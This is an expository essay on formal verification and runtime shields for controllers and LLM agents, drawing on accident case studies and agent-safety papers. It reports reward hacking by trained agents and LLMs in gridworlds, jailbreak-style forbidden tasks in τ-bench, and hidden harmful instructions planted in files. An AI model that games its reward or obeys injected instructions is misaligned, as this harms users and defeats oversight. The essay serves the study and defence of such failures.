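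In the side-effects world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. A box is in the way. The shortest path pushes it into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, and this costs ten points on the hidden score. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the totals:

| Path | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
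| Straight to the goal, with the box in the corner | 45 | 35 |
| A detour that pushes the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

The grid has 36 cells, so there are at most 36 × 35 = 1,260 arrangements of agent and box. A laptop could list them all in an instant and prove that no path earns more than 45 points. The proof would be correct, but the path it certifies as optimal ruins the box.

In the boat-race world, the agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track. It earns three points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses one for each step. Moving back and forth across a single arrow for 100 steps earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points, the same as sailing clockwise around the track.

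Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on both worlds. Both learned to ignore where the box ended up in one world and to move back and forth instead of racing in the other. Leike and colleagues don't blame the algorithms, which maximized their reward as intended.

Language models can make the same mistakes. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the worlds to text and shortened each attempt to 50 steps. In the boat race, their results included:

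| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), trained on the visible reward | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed around the track, while the trained models went back and forth. Their visible rewards were almost the same, so the difference in behavior could hardly be seen from those figures alone. The untrained Qwen2.5 models did badly on both measures, so training on the reward produced the gap.

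The results for untrained models are harder to interpret because the instructions didn't mention the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. They emphasize that this is still far below 48, but the rise suggests much of the model's failure came from not knowing the task.

Even the hidden score can measure the wrong thing. One of the other worlds tests whether an agent will accept being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well there, but its written reasoning showed it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect.

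Gallego tested whether language models could discover the hidden objective from one-bit warnings that an action was dangerous. In the side-effects world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash typically pushed the box into the corner when they could reflect only on their visible reward. With warnings, both typically found the detour within three rounds of three attempts. One rule they wrote was that entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous.

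These warnings came from the hidden score itself, so the method needs a person or system that can already recognize the harm. It is also sensitive to false alarms. When at least 10% of harmless steps triggered a warning, Claude's hidden score in this world fell back to 35, the score for the shortest path.

A complete list of states doesn't show that the box matters, but it becomes very useful once someone has noticed that it does. The property "the box is never in a corner" is easy to write, and checking it in 1,260 states takes very little time.

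### Whether harm can be specified at all

Some researchers doubt that anyone could ever write a complete specification of harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a short account of work in progress, offers a mathematical argument. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful and I the AI's specification of harm. The entropy H(O) measures uncertainty about O in bits, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 and a certainty has 0. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who knows I. Young's theorem is that for an external concept such as harm, if H(O) > 0, then

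I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains, however much data the AI learns from.

The result depends heavily on the word "external". Young derives it partly from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. On its own, this theorem allows the two sides to be equal. Suppose O is whether two aircraft break the separation rule that defines a near mid-air collision, and the specification applies exactly this rule to their true positions. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so H(O) > 0, but I always equals O, so no uncertainty remains. To get a strict inequality, one has to assume that harm has some aspect no specification can capture, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

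For many harms the assumption is plausible. If nine people in ten call an act harmful, no specification can fully predict a randomly chosen person's verdict, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. Young suggests measuring such disagreements in large studies, for example on medical triage.

But premise 4 requires only that the property rule out the harm, and a cautious property can do this while also forbidding many harmless things. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, ten pairs of aircraft break the separation rule and one of those pairs collides. Someone who knows only whether each pair broke the rule can't tell which of the ten collided, so the rule is incomplete in Young's sense. It still rules out collisions, because aircraft can't collide without breaking it.

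A minimum separation works well because instruments can measure it, experts broadly agree on it, and pilots can obey it and still fly. Broader harms usually lack at least one of these advantages. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds personally thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine could easily prove that an order contains no sequence from a list of known dangerous ones, but the order could still encode a new pathogen.

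When each property is narrow, engineers also need many of them. Two aircraft can keep their distance while one flies into the ground, which is why existing collision-avoidance systems don't order descents at low altitude. Engineers can add properties as they think of new harms or as accidents reveal them, but checking the controller's states can't establish whether their list of harms is complete.

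Young proposes relying less on definitions of harm and more on physical limits to a machine's speed, force and reach, much as a circuit breaker trips at a certain current whatever the software is doing. These limits are also narrow specifications, but good ones, because people can measure them and the software can't override them. How much they protect depends on what the machine is connected to. A limit on the motor's force could keep the arm at the crossing from crushing a car, but it wouldn't stop the arm from rising as a train approaches.

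## Accidents and the safety record of checked controllers

Accidents show which of the four premises fail in practice, but interpreting them correctly requires knowing how thoroughly the controller was checked beforehand. A crash is no evidence against proofs if the software had only passed tests, and even if the software had a proof, the crash may have started in a part that the proof didn't cover.

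### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), found no evidence that either unit had malfunctioned.

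The TCAS computers in two nearby aircraft coordinate their advisories by radio, so if one crew receives "climb", the other receives "descend". The pilots then fly the maneuver by hand. That night both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its advisory was to descend. But seven seconds earlier, an air traffic controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, had told the Tupolev's crew to descend as well.

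| Time (UTC) | Event | Boeing's vertical speed (ft/min) | Tupolev's vertical speed (ft/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | Air traffic control tells the Tupolev to descend | 0 | about 0 |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb | 0 | about −150 |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster | about −1,450 | about −1,850 |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster | about −2,450 | about −2,050 |
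| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | about −2,400 | about −1,850 |

The Tupolev's crew kept following the instruction from the ground. A copilot who had no assigned duties on the flight twice pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but nobody acted on it. The air traffic controller was covering two workstations alone and turned to another aircraft once the Tupolev began to descend. The Boeing's crew reported its TCAS descent 23 seconds after the advisory, but nobody in Zurich noticed the message.

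Version 7 of TCAS II, which both aircraft carried, could reverse its advisories if the situation changed, for example because one crew flew the wrong way. BFU lists the conditions:

1. The reversed advisories would separate the aircraft by more than the original ones would, and by more than 100 feet.
2. The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
3. At least nine seconds have passed since the first advisory.
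4. At least four seconds remain before the predicted collision.

Eight seconds before the collision, the two aircraft were still within 100 feet in altitude, so the second condition for a reversal was not met. TCAS kept advising the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb until they collided. The designers had added these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

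BFU identified two immediate causes: the late instruction from the ground and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it against the advisory. It also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited maneuvers opposite to an advisory but also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from the European air traffic organization, adds a flaw in the reversal logic as a contributory factor. It lists the same flaw as a factor in an accident near Yaizu, Japan, the year before.

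These accounts are compatible. The software followed its rules, but those rules did not adequately handle two aircraft descending together. Premise 2 of the argument failed. The advisories keep aircraft apart when both crews follow them, and the designers knew that some crews wouldn't, which is partly why they included reversals. But the reversal logic assumed that a crew flying the wrong way would soon open up a gap of 100 feet.

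Air traffic control also assumed that a pilot's report of an advisory would arrive in time and that somebody would hear it. Under its procedures, staff were not to interfere with an aircraft once the pilot had made that report.

### What people had checked in TCAS II

Nancy Leveson and colleagues wrote requirements for TCAS II as a formal state machine in the early 1990s, which made it possible to model check them. In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (1998), Chan, Anderson and colleagues checked a significant part of version 6.00, a preliminary specification dated March 1993. They had no access to later versions, so their results don't verify the system on the aircraft that collided over Überlingen.

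Their model had 227 true-or-false variables and about 1.4 × 10^65 states, of which at least 9.6 × 10^56 were reachable. Symbolic model checking handled this on a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory, and no property they list took as long as seven minutes. Some of the results were:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Every step of the machine's internal processing ends | True |
| No "descend" advisory appears below 1,000 feet above the ground | True |
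| No "increase descent" advisory appears below 1,450 feet | False |
| When the advisory is "climb", the displayed target is a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute | False |

The third property failed because of a typing error, a ">" where the specification needed "≤". The fourth failed in a three-step run in which TCAS advises a descent, then a faster descent, and then reverses to "climb". The pilot's display would then show "climb" with a target descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute or more. As far as Chan and colleagues knew, nobody had noticed this before.

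To keep the model manageable, they treated the part of the specification that deals with other aircraft as an environment that could do almost anything. This produced some spurious counterexamples. In one, an advisory jumped from "increase climb" to "increase descent" in a single step. The full specification forbids this, so they had to add that restriction to the model.

The reported properties concern whether one aircraft's computer is consistent and obeys its height limits. None of them covers whether two aircraft will miss each other. Proving that would have required a model of how the aircraft move and how the pilots respond, like the models later built for ACAS X. A complete check of version 7 against the same properties could have succeeded without revealing the problem at Überlingen.

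Engineers instead tested version 7's advisory logic by simulation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes stress tests designed to expose the limits of the logic's performance. *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2009) states that the reversal logic rested on assumptions and engineering judgment that operational experience later called into question.

The flaw took a long time to fix. In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS advisories even against instructions from the ground. A proposal to change the reversal logic followed in 2004. FlightGlobal reports that researchers found eight other European cases of the same weakness over five years, and that in each only chance prevented a collision.

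The new version, 7.1, monitors whether the aircraft is complying with its advisory and can reverse that advisory even when the two aircraft are within 100 feet of each other (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). It also replaces the advisory "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "level off". Boeing doubted that the change was worth the money. In comments published by EASA, the European regulator, it called the benefit "very arguable" and warned that the "level off" advisory could cause unnecessarily aggressive maneuvers. *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, gives December 2015 as the European deadline for upgrading older aircraft, more than 13 years after the collision.

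### Braking on a wet runway

The landing accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 involved a much smaller piece of logic. An Airbus A320 has spoilers, panels on top of the wings that press the aircraft onto the runway and slow it down, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forward. Either can be disastrous in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's computers therefore kept both systems locked until the aircraft appeared to be on the ground. For the spoilers, the rule was:

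(left leg loaded ∧ right leg loaded) ∨ wheels spinning

A main landing-gear leg counted as loaded if it carried at least 6.3 tonnes, and the wheels counted as spinning if they turned at a speed corresponding to 72 knots. The reversers required both legs to be loaded.

At Warsaw the crew expected a crosswind and landed fast, with the right wing low, but the wind had shifted to a tailwind. According to the Polish accident investigators, the right wheels touched down 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway, and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. Until then the left leg carried no load, and the right wheels were sliding over the water and not spinning fast enough. The spoilers and reversers deployed only after the second touchdown, and the wheel brakes began working about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at about 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two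 of the 70 people on board died.

The rule has three yes-or-no inputs, so a table of eight rows covers it completely. A check of that table would have confirmed the property "the spoilers stay in unless both legs are loaded or the wheels are spinning", and the property held throughout the accident. The error was in the domain knowledge, in Zave and Jackson's sense, which was the belief that an aircraft on the runway always satisfies one of the two conditions. Premise 4 failed because the checked property protected against spoilers deploying in the air but didn't rule out an aircraft that couldn't brake.

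Airbus built and tested this logic to a specification, but there is no public record of a formal proof, so the accident is weak evidence about verified software. The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and listed the design of the braking system and a lack of information in the operating manual as contributing factors. Airbus later reduced the load required on each leg to about two tonnes. This makes a delay less likely on a one-sided landing but leaves a smaller margin against deployment during a bounce.

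### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her.

The second movement followed a programmed rule. The car was supposed to stay where it was after some kinds of collision, and to pull over after others so that it wouldn't block traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, for which the rule was to pull over. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have realized that something had happened and wouldn't have continued without checking.

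A simplified version of the rule fits in a table with two rows:

| Classification | Action |
|---|---|
| Frontal collision | stay |
| Side collision | pull over |

Checking the rows would show that the car does what the rule requires for each classification, but not whether the classification is right or whether it is ever safe to pull over without knowing where the person is. Premise 2 failed because the input to the rule was wrong. Premise 4 would have failed even with the correct input if a real side collision had left a pedestrian trapped.

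The gate controller at the level crossing had no way to detect the stuck arm, but one of the car's side cameras recorded the pedestrian's legs throughout. The software failed to recognize and track them, so the information never reached the rule. Better perception or a more cautious rule could have prevented the second movement without any new sensors.

Cruise had tested its software extensively in simulation and on public roads, but such testing does not prove software safe. In November 2023 it recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after a collision like this one. California had already suspended its permits, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

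### A rounding error at Balancer

On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, a group of programs on Ethereum and other blockchains where people deposit tokens in shared pools and others pay to swap one token for another. These programs seem ideal for exhaustive checking because they have no sensors or moving parts and anyone can read their code.

The weakness was in how some pools rounded numbers. To compare tokens of different value, the code multiplied each amount by an exchange rate and rounded the result down to a whole number of the smallest units. With a made-up rate of 1.1, this gives:

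| Amount | Exact result | Rounded down | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000,009 | 9,900,009.9 | 9,900,009 | less than 0.00001% |
| 9 | 9.9 | 9 | about 9% |

When someone asked for a fixed amount of a token, the pool calculated the price from the rounded figure, so it charged slightly too little. The developers had noted in a code comment that this rounding didn't always go in the right direction, but they expected the effect to be minimal, which it was for ordinary balances.

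The attackers first used large swaps to reduce a pool's holdings of a token to a handful of units, then made many tiny swaps while the error was large. Each tiny swap lowered the pool's calculated value, and so the price of a share in the pool. The attackers could then buy shares for less than they were worth and exchange them for the real tokens. Because the system settled each batch of swaps at the end, they didn't need to own the tokens they were trading along the way.

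Several security firms had audited Balancer's second version, including Certora, which makes a tool that proves properties of such programs. But verifying one contract doesn't verify the others, so the attack doesn't by itself show that a formally verified system failed. A proof that the central vault records every deposit correctly, for example, would still hold while a pool charged the wrong price. No sound proof could have shown that rounding never favors the trader in these pools under all conditions, because that was false. A proof that assumed large balances could have been correct, and the attack would then have worked by breaking that assumption.

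The loss therefore counts against audited code, and mainly against premise 1, because no check had covered every possible sequence of swaps for the property that mattered. Balancer paused the affected pools that it could still pause. Its third version, which handles rounding differently, was unaffected.

### Software proved with the B method

Railways provide better evidence about controllers that people have proved correct. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to SACEM, a speed-protection system that entered service on a suburban line in Paris in the late 1980s. A formal analysis of its specification uncovered major safety problems that other methods had missed. RATP, the city's transport operator, then asked for the B method on Line 14, its first fully automated metro line.

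B relies on proof instead of enumeration. Engineers describe the program's variables, the operations that change them, and an invariant that must always hold. A tool then generates proof obligations, statements that someone has to prove, including one that each operation preserves the invariant. For a gate that counts trains, the invariant could be

gate = up ⇒ trains = 0

and the operation for an approaching train could be

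trains := trains + 1; gate := down

If the invariant holds before this operation, it also holds afterwards, because the operation leaves the gate down. This argument covers every possible number of trains without anyone having to list them. Engineers then refine the description step by step until a program can translate it into ordinary code, and each refinement brings its own proof obligations. The final version has to use numbers of limited size, so the engineers must also prove that the counter never overflows.

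Two projects in Paris give an idea of the scale:

| | Lines of B | Proof obligations | Share that needed manual proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Line 14 | over 115,000 | 27,800 | 8.1% |
| Roissy airport shuttle | 183,000 | 43,610 | 3.3% |

On Line 14, people had to help with about 2,250 proofs. The safety-critical software locates trains, supervises their speed and applies the brakes. Both projects used proofs instead of unit tests for this software, but still tested the assembled system.

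Line 14 opened in October 1998. In 2007 Thierry Lecomte and colleagues reported that no bug had appeared in the proved software since the proofs were finished, either in later tests or in service, and that it was still running as version 1.0. This is an impressive record for a system of that size, but the people reporting it have a stake in the method. Lecomte works for CLEARSY, which develops the main B tool, and he also co-wrote the 2026 history.

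The safety record also reflects more than the software. The trains run on a closed line with platform doors, and the engineers controlled much of the environment that their proofs assumed. On another project, for a controller made by Alstom, engineers had used B to prove that the software matched its specification, but this didn't establish that the algorithm kept trains safe. They needed a second set of models to relate the protection zones the software calculated to the trains' actual positions. In New York, engineers used similar modelling to identify assumptions about other subsystems, which they then had to pass on to the people responsible for those subsystems.

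Configuration data needs its own check. The same program may run on many lines, each with its own track layout and speed limits, and a wrong number in that data can make correct software dangerous. When Siemens tried out an automatic checker on data with three deliberate errors, it found all three and a real defect that manual review had missed.

### A high-speed train at La Milesse

In December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes passed over a diverging switch at La Milesse at 165 kilometers per hour. The limit there was 100, but the cab signalling system incorrectly displayed 170. Sideways acceleration in a curve grows with the square of the speed, so the sideways forces were about 2.7 times as large as at the limit.

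The driver stayed within the displayed speed, and the system detected no excess speed. A property such as "the train never exceeds its authorized speed" held throughout the incident. French investigators traced the incident to an error in the configuration data that verification had not detected. If a proof had used the correct limit, premise 3 would have failed, because the system on the train had a different number. With the wrong limit, the proof would have applied to the real system, but premise 4 would have failed.

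ter Beek and colleagues don't report that anyone had formally proved this software or its data. The response to the investigators' recommendations was in fact to call for formal proof tools, so the incident is evidence of what can go wrong without them, at least for data that nobody has checked against the track.

Their history describes no accident caused by formally proved railway software. That absence deserves some weight, since the methods have been in use for over 30 years and one of Alstom's B-based products runs on more than 100 lines. But the history is openly selective and set out to trace how the methods developed, so it could easily have omitted an accident. They also know of no published evidence of projects that substantially failed to adopt formal methods, though they suspect that such failures happened and received little publicity.

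### Why a list of accidents gives no failure rate

The cases above were chosen because they are instructive, and official investigations have a similar bias. In 2024 BEA-TT, which investigates land transport accidents in France, received reports of nearly 2,700 accidents and incidents, briefly analyzed 710 and opened 13 investigations. BEA-TT (2025) explains the choices. Three of the five road investigations involved electric vehicles, and another examined the interface between road and rail from a new angle. For 2025, BEA-TT's *bilan de l’année 2025* gives nearly the same number of reported events but only nine investigations. The drop reflects how many events the investigators thought worth studying in depth, so it is not evidence that transport became safer.

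Choosing cases this way is sensible for learning new lessons, but it overrepresents unusual failures and leaves out the accidents that a controller prevents. When TCAS separates two aircraft, there is usually no crash site or public inquiry. A list of crashes would also have left out the European near collisions described above.

Even a complete list would lack a denominator. Suppose that two groups of controllers do the same job, with these invented figures:

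| | Accidents | Hours in service | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 3 | 30 million | 0.1 |
| Only tested | 2 | 2 million | 1 |

The proved controllers have more accidents in total but are ten times as safe. A reader who saw only the list of accidents would probably conclude that they are less safe.

A record with no failures is also limited evidence of safety. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so T hours without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T. If 20 trains ran for 20 hours a day during the first nine years of Line 14, they ran for about 1.3 million train-hours, which rules out only rates above roughly 2.3 × 10^−6 per hour.

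For software at the two highest safety levels, European railway standards set maximum failure rates between 10^−7 and 10^−9 per hour. Demonstrating a rate of 10^−9 from operating experience alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 20,000 years for those 20 trains. For rates this low, people have to rely on proofs and engineering arguments, and accident statistics can only show that those arguments were badly wrong.

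A useful comparison would measure accidents and near misses per hour, or per dangerous situation, for proved and unproved controllers that do the same work under the same reporting rules. It would also need to account for other differences, because an operator who pays for formal proofs probably also pays for backup hardware and experienced staff. Comparing the same line before and after a change of software would remove only some of these differences. The railway history contains no such comparison and identifies only one cost-benefit analysis of formal methods in its field.

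The work on TCAS came closer, because simulation can test two versions of a controller on exactly the same encounters. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that independent groups tested version 7.1 on recorded traffic from several European sources, Boston and New York, and found it safe and effective. Unlike accident reports, such tests include the total number of encounters, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Their results still depend on how often the simulated pilots are assumed to fly the wrong way, which was the assumption that mattered most at Überlingen.

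## Finite workflows and permission rules around language models

The language model inside an AI agent has far too many states to list, even though it is formally a finite Markov chain. Many developers therefore put the model inside a small workflow whose states they can list. The model writes text and proposes tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this email", and ordinary software either carries them out or rejects them. The workflow is then the controller, with the language model as part of its environment.

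### A workflow with five states

Suppose a company uses an agent to write to its customers. The workflow starts in DRAFT and follows this table:

| State | Event | Next state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAFT | the model finishes a text | CHECK | run the automatic checks |
| CHECK | a check fails | DRAFT | return the text to the model |
| CHECK | all checks pass | APPROVE | show the text to a person |
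| APPROVE | the person rejects it | DRAFT | return the text to the model |
| APPROVE | the person approves it | SEND | do nothing |
| SEND | the mail server is ready | DONE | send the message |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and triggers no action. The company wants the workflow never to send a message without an earlier approval. In temporal logic this is

¬send W approve

where W means "weak until": there is no sending until an approval, and none at all if no approval ever comes. The proof takes three steps:

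1. Only the last row sends a message, and it applies only in SEND.
2. The workflow starts in DRAFT, so it must enter SEND before it can send anything. Only the fifth row enters SEND.
3. The fifth row requires a person's approval.

The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it still holds if the company switches to another model or if hostile text manipulates the current one. But it assumes that the workflow is the only way to send mail. If the model can also reach the mailbox through another tool, a message can go out without the last row, so step 1 is false for the running system.

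### What the transitions leave open

The proof holds whatever the message contains. If the model writes a payment request with one wrong digit in the account number, the workflow goes through the same five states as it would with the right number.

The message sent might not be the one the person approved. Its text is part of the system's state, but the five names don't include it. If a programmer has the model shorten the message in SEND to fit a phone screen, every transition stays the same, but the customer receives text that nobody approved. A program can easily prevent this by storing the approved text and refusing to send anything else.

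Controlling what the approval was based on is harder. The event "the person approves it" records the same click whether the person compared the whole message with the contract or read only a summary written by the same model, after reviewing nearly two hundred other items that day. A second reviewer might help, but not if both read the same misleading summary.

The table also does not cover what the recipient does, such as paying the wrong account or forwarding a confidential attachment. In a test, the world outside the agent can be finite too. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates practice environments in which mock services replace real ones, so the environment's state is just the contents of a few small databases, but nobody has a similar list of states for a customer.

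### Shields and their safe sets

The workflow above fixes the order of every step. A shield is more permissive because it blocks an agent's action only if the environment could then make harm unavoidable.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's data. The main disk can fail at any time, but one backup is always enough to restore the data. Moving a backup to another drive can fail partway and destroy the backup.

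| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Two backups | wait | Two backups |
| Two backups | delete a backup | One backup |
| One backup | wait | One backup |
| One backup | copy the backup | Two backups, One backup |
| One backup | move the backup | Moving |
| One backup | delete the backup | No backup |
| Moving | continue | One backup, No backup |
| Moving | cancel | One backup, No backup |
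| No backup | make a new backup | One backup, Lost |
| No backup | wait | No backup, Lost |

To find the safe set, start with all five states, remove the harmful one, and then keep removing any state in which every action could lead to a state already removed:

| Round | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost | The data is gone |
| 2 | No backup | Both actions can lead to Lost |
| 3 | Moving | Both actions can lead to No backup |
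| 4 | nothing | Each remaining state has an action that stays within the set |

The procedure always stops, because each round except the last removes at least one of finitely many states. In this example, the safe set consists of the states Two backups and One backup. The shield permits an action only if all its possible results are in this set, so with one backup left, the agent may wait or copy but not move or delete. With two backups, it may delete one. By the same induction as for the gate, no agent behind this shield can lose the data in this model.

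A simpler filter might block only actions that could lose the data in the next step. It would permit the move, since Moving is two steps away from Lost. But once the agent is in Moving, it has no action that is sure to save the backup.

The result is only as accurate as the table's third column. If a fire could destroy the main disk and every backup at once, every state could lead to Lost, and the safe set would be empty. The procedure would reveal this only if the model included the fire.

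*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; AAAI 2018) brought shields into machine learning. Its shield enforces a property written in temporal logic while an agent learns by trial and error. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision or corrects any chosen action that would violate the property.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes shields from a model containing only the features relevant to safety. Users can set a limit on the probability of harm, or have the tool assume the worst possible outcome of each random event, as in the backup example.

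### Rules about the order of tool calls

A customer-service agent often causes harm by taking an otherwise harmless action at the wrong time, such as opening an order before checking who is asking. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about when an agent may take an action. One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the user, and only if the user owns the order. When the model proposes a tool call, a solver checks whether the sequence of calls, including the new one, can still satisfy all the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

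Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the record consistent with the rules. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The results for 115 ordinary retail tasks included:

| Model | Followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Followed the rules and finished the task, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
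| GPT-5 | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |

In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful task in five of them without Agent-C and in none with it.

The 100% figures are what the proof predicts, so they mainly show that the software works as designed, not that the rules are right. The proof also reduces the conversation to a record of tool calls, their results and some database entries, and it assumes that no other process changes the database.

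Some rules require the user's explicit confirmation, which the agent records by calling *action_confirmed*, a tool that does nothing else. The guarantee therefore depends on the model calling this tool only when the user has agreed. If the model misreads "let me think about it" as a yes and calls the tool, the record will contain an approval and the solver will find no violation.

Agent-C also applies a weaker test than a shield does. It checks that some continuation satisfies the rules, while a shield requires one that the environment can't prevent. The difference usually doesn't matter for rules about the order of the agent's own calls. It would matter in the backup example, because a lucky move does preserve the data.

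*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) models the environment as an opponent. The system starts from a company manual in plain language. One example, for booking business trips, requires the agent to check the distance first, forbids flights under 500 kilometers, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full. Language models translate the manual into rules in temporal logic and constraints on the details of each call. A program then turns the temporal rules into a finite graph in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses results. At each point, the graph shows which calls are unsafe and which bring the task closer to completion, so MENTOR can suggest a next step when it blocks a call.

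Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent got right in all five of five attempts. These are some of the results when MENTOR gave its advice as text:

| Model | Domain | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Bank | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 | Bank | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Operations | 62% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 23% | 26% |

The standard errors are mostly between four and seven percentage points, so the last difference may be due to chance. An agent can also fail by leaving a task unfinished, so these figures don't measure safety alone.

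One model translates the manual into formal rules, another writes test cases from the same manual, and a third settles disagreements between them. Anand and colleagues state that agreement is some evidence that the rules match the manual but doesn't prove it. If both models misread a sentence in the same way, the tests won't reveal the mistake. Another limitation is that MENTOR controls only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from telling a customer something false.

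### A bound on the probability of harm

A shield that forbids every conceivable loss may forbid too much. Suppose the main disk in the backup example fails with a probability of 1% per step, and the company accepts a 5% risk of losing its data over ten steps. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of loss within k steps that any agent could cause from state s. It is 1 in Lost, and in any other state it is 0 for k = 0. For larger k, it follows from

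V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{k−1}(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Suppose the filter forbids moves but permits deleting the last backup. The worst agent would delete it at once and then wait for nine steps, with a risk of 1 − 0.99^9, or 8.6%. If the filter also forbids waiting without a backup, the worst agent can only alternate between deleting and making a new one. This exposes the data five times, and the risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, which is within the limit.

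In practice nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, estimate them from an agent's logs and allow for the estimates being wrong. If an action has k possible results and the estimate uses n observations, the total difference between the true and estimated probabilities is at most

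β = √((2/n) × ln((2^k − 2) × R/δ))

for all R pairs of state and action at once, with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose that R = 100, δ = 0.05, and one of an action's two possible results never appeared in 4,000 observations. Then β is about 0.064, and the calculation has to allow for a probability of up to β/2, or 3.2%, for the result that nobody has seen. If an action has too few observations, the calculation assumes its worst possible result.

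This caution mattered in their main experiment, where an agent in a simulated file system was supposed to change a file in a protected directory after receiving confirmation. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never caused harm. A filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified a risk of zero, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The cautious filter blocked the harmful routes while forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs.

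Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind the cautious filter, six of them based on language models, for 150 runs each. In some runs, a file contained hidden instructions to do harm. Without the filter, between zero and 84.7% of each controller's runs ended in harm. With it, none of the 1,050 runs did, which puts the average rate below about 0.29% with 95% confidence, by the same 3/T calculation used for the trains on Line 14. One of the smaller models did no harm with the filter but never completed the task, with or without it.

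The abstraction reduces the whole transcript of a run to four yes-or-no facts: whether the agent is in the protected directory, can write there, has confirmation, and has issued a destructive command. The guarantee requires that, given these facts and the next action, nothing else in the transcript affects what happens next.

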